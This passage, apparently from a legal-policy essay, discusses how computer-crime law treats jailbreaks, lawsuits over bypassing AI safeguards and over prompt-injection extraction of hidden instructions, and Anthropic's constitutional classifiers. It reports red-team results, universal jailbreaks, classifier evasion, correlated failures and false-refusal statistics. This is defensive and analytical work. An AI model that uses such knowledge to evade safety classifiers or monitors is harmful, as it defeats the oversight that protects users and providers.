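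Another part of the Act prohibits intentionally causing damage without authorization by knowingly sending information or commands. The Act defines damage as "any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system" or information, so the choice between definitions of integrity could have criminal consequences. A jailbreak impairs integrity if the term means that a system behaves as its owner intends, but not if it means that nobody has altered the system. *Van Buren* supports the second, narrower reading, because the court described the Act's definitions of damage and loss as concerned with "technological harms", such as corrupted files. But the case was not about damage, so that remark does not settle the question.

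Companies that have gone to court over such attacks have had other grounds to rely on. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group for allegedly selling a way to make harmful images with its AI service. The group got round the service's safeguards, but it also used customers' stolen access keys. In February 2025, the medical AI company OpenEvidence accused a rival of using prompt injection to extract its model's hidden instructions. It also alleged that the rival had registered with a doctor's identification number that was not its own. In either case, a court could find unauthorized access because of the credentials used, without deciding whether tricking the model would have been enough.

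### Enforcing written rules with classifiers

If the violation is that a model produced forbidden content, a provider can look for that content directly. It writes rules about what the model may help with, then trains separate classifiers to check users' requests and the model's answers against those rules. The classifiers don't need information about who the user is or how an attack works.

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic describe a system of this kind. Its designers write the rules in ordinary language. For example, the rules might allow questions about common household chemicals but forbid questions about obtaining restricted ones. A language model then produces many examples of allowed and forbidden conversations, and the designers train the classifiers on them. One classifier checks the request x. Another checks the answer repeatedly while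 the model is writing it. If s_in and s_out are their scores and t_in and t_out the thresholds, the user receives the k-th token only if

s_in(x) < t_in and s_out(y₁ … yⱼ) < t_out for every j up to k

Schneider's monitor can enforce this condition exactly, because it needs only the current conversation and can stop the answer just before the score crosses the threshold. It cannot enforce the written rule, because the scores are only a learned estimate of whether the text breaks that rule. Still, judging the text is easier than checking road-sign labels, because a classifier can recognise that an answer concerns nerve agents without being able to write that answer.

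The first version withstood more than 3,000 hours of attempts by outside testers, none of whom found a universal jailbreak, but it refused too many harmless requests and took too much computation for everyday use. In automated tests with 10,000 prompts, a more practical second version reduced the share of successful jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. In a public challenge in February 2025, four participants got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

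*Constitutional Classifiers++*, published by Anthropic researchers in January 2026, describes a design that needs less computation. The system runs a quick check on every conversation and a more thorough classifier only on those that look suspicious. The classifier also reads the request and answer together, because an answer can seem harmless without the question. The system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, and testers found one serious vulnerability in about 1,700 hours.

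Even low rates of false refusal affect many people. Suppose a provider receives a million requests, 100 of which are harmful, and its classifier catches 95.6% of the harmful ones.

| Harmless requests refused | Harmless people turned away | Share of refusals that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | About 3,800 | 2.5% |
| 0.05% | About 500 | 16% |

Most refusals in this example are mistakes in both cases, because harmful requests are so rare. A biology student is also far more likely to be refused than someone asking for a recipe, so the average rate understates how often people who work near a forbidden subject are wrongly refused. The classifier classifies requests by their text, not their purpose. If a toxicologist and a poisoner send the same question, it must treat them alike unless the provider has some other way to tell them apart. The provider could verify professionals and give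 them a version with fewer restrictions. That brings back ordinary access control, with rules about who may receive which answers.

A second classifier adds less protection if it fails on the same inputs as the main model. Suppose 10% of attacks work on the model and the classifier misses 5% of attacks. If these failures are independent, 0.5% of attacks succeed. If every attack the classifier misses also works on the model, 5% succeed. Vassilev and colleagues warn of such correlated failures and add that tests may underestimate what attackers with more time, resources or luck can do.

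Later work supports the warning. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported an automated attack that found universal jailbreaks against both Anthropic's classifiers and the one that screens requests to GPT-5. The attack triggers many refusals while it searches, so a provider that monitors whole accounts, not just single conversations, may notice it. Providers also need to keep updating their classifiers, which is easier than retraining the main model. NIST (2026) has argued that AI systems in general should be continuously monitored and updated, based on a proof that extends Gödel's reasoning about the limits of formal systems.

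Many companies no longer consider a model's own refusals sufficient protection. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that, in comments to NIST, Perplexity, the Frontier Model Forum, Elastic and CrowdStrike all called for at least one deterministic layer of enforcement outside the model, meaning fixed rules that always give the same result for the same input. Such rules work well for an agent's actions but less well for a jailbreak that produces only text, because no fixed rule separates a dangerous explanation from a harmless one on the same subject. An attacker may also be able to fool a learned classifier placed outside the main model.
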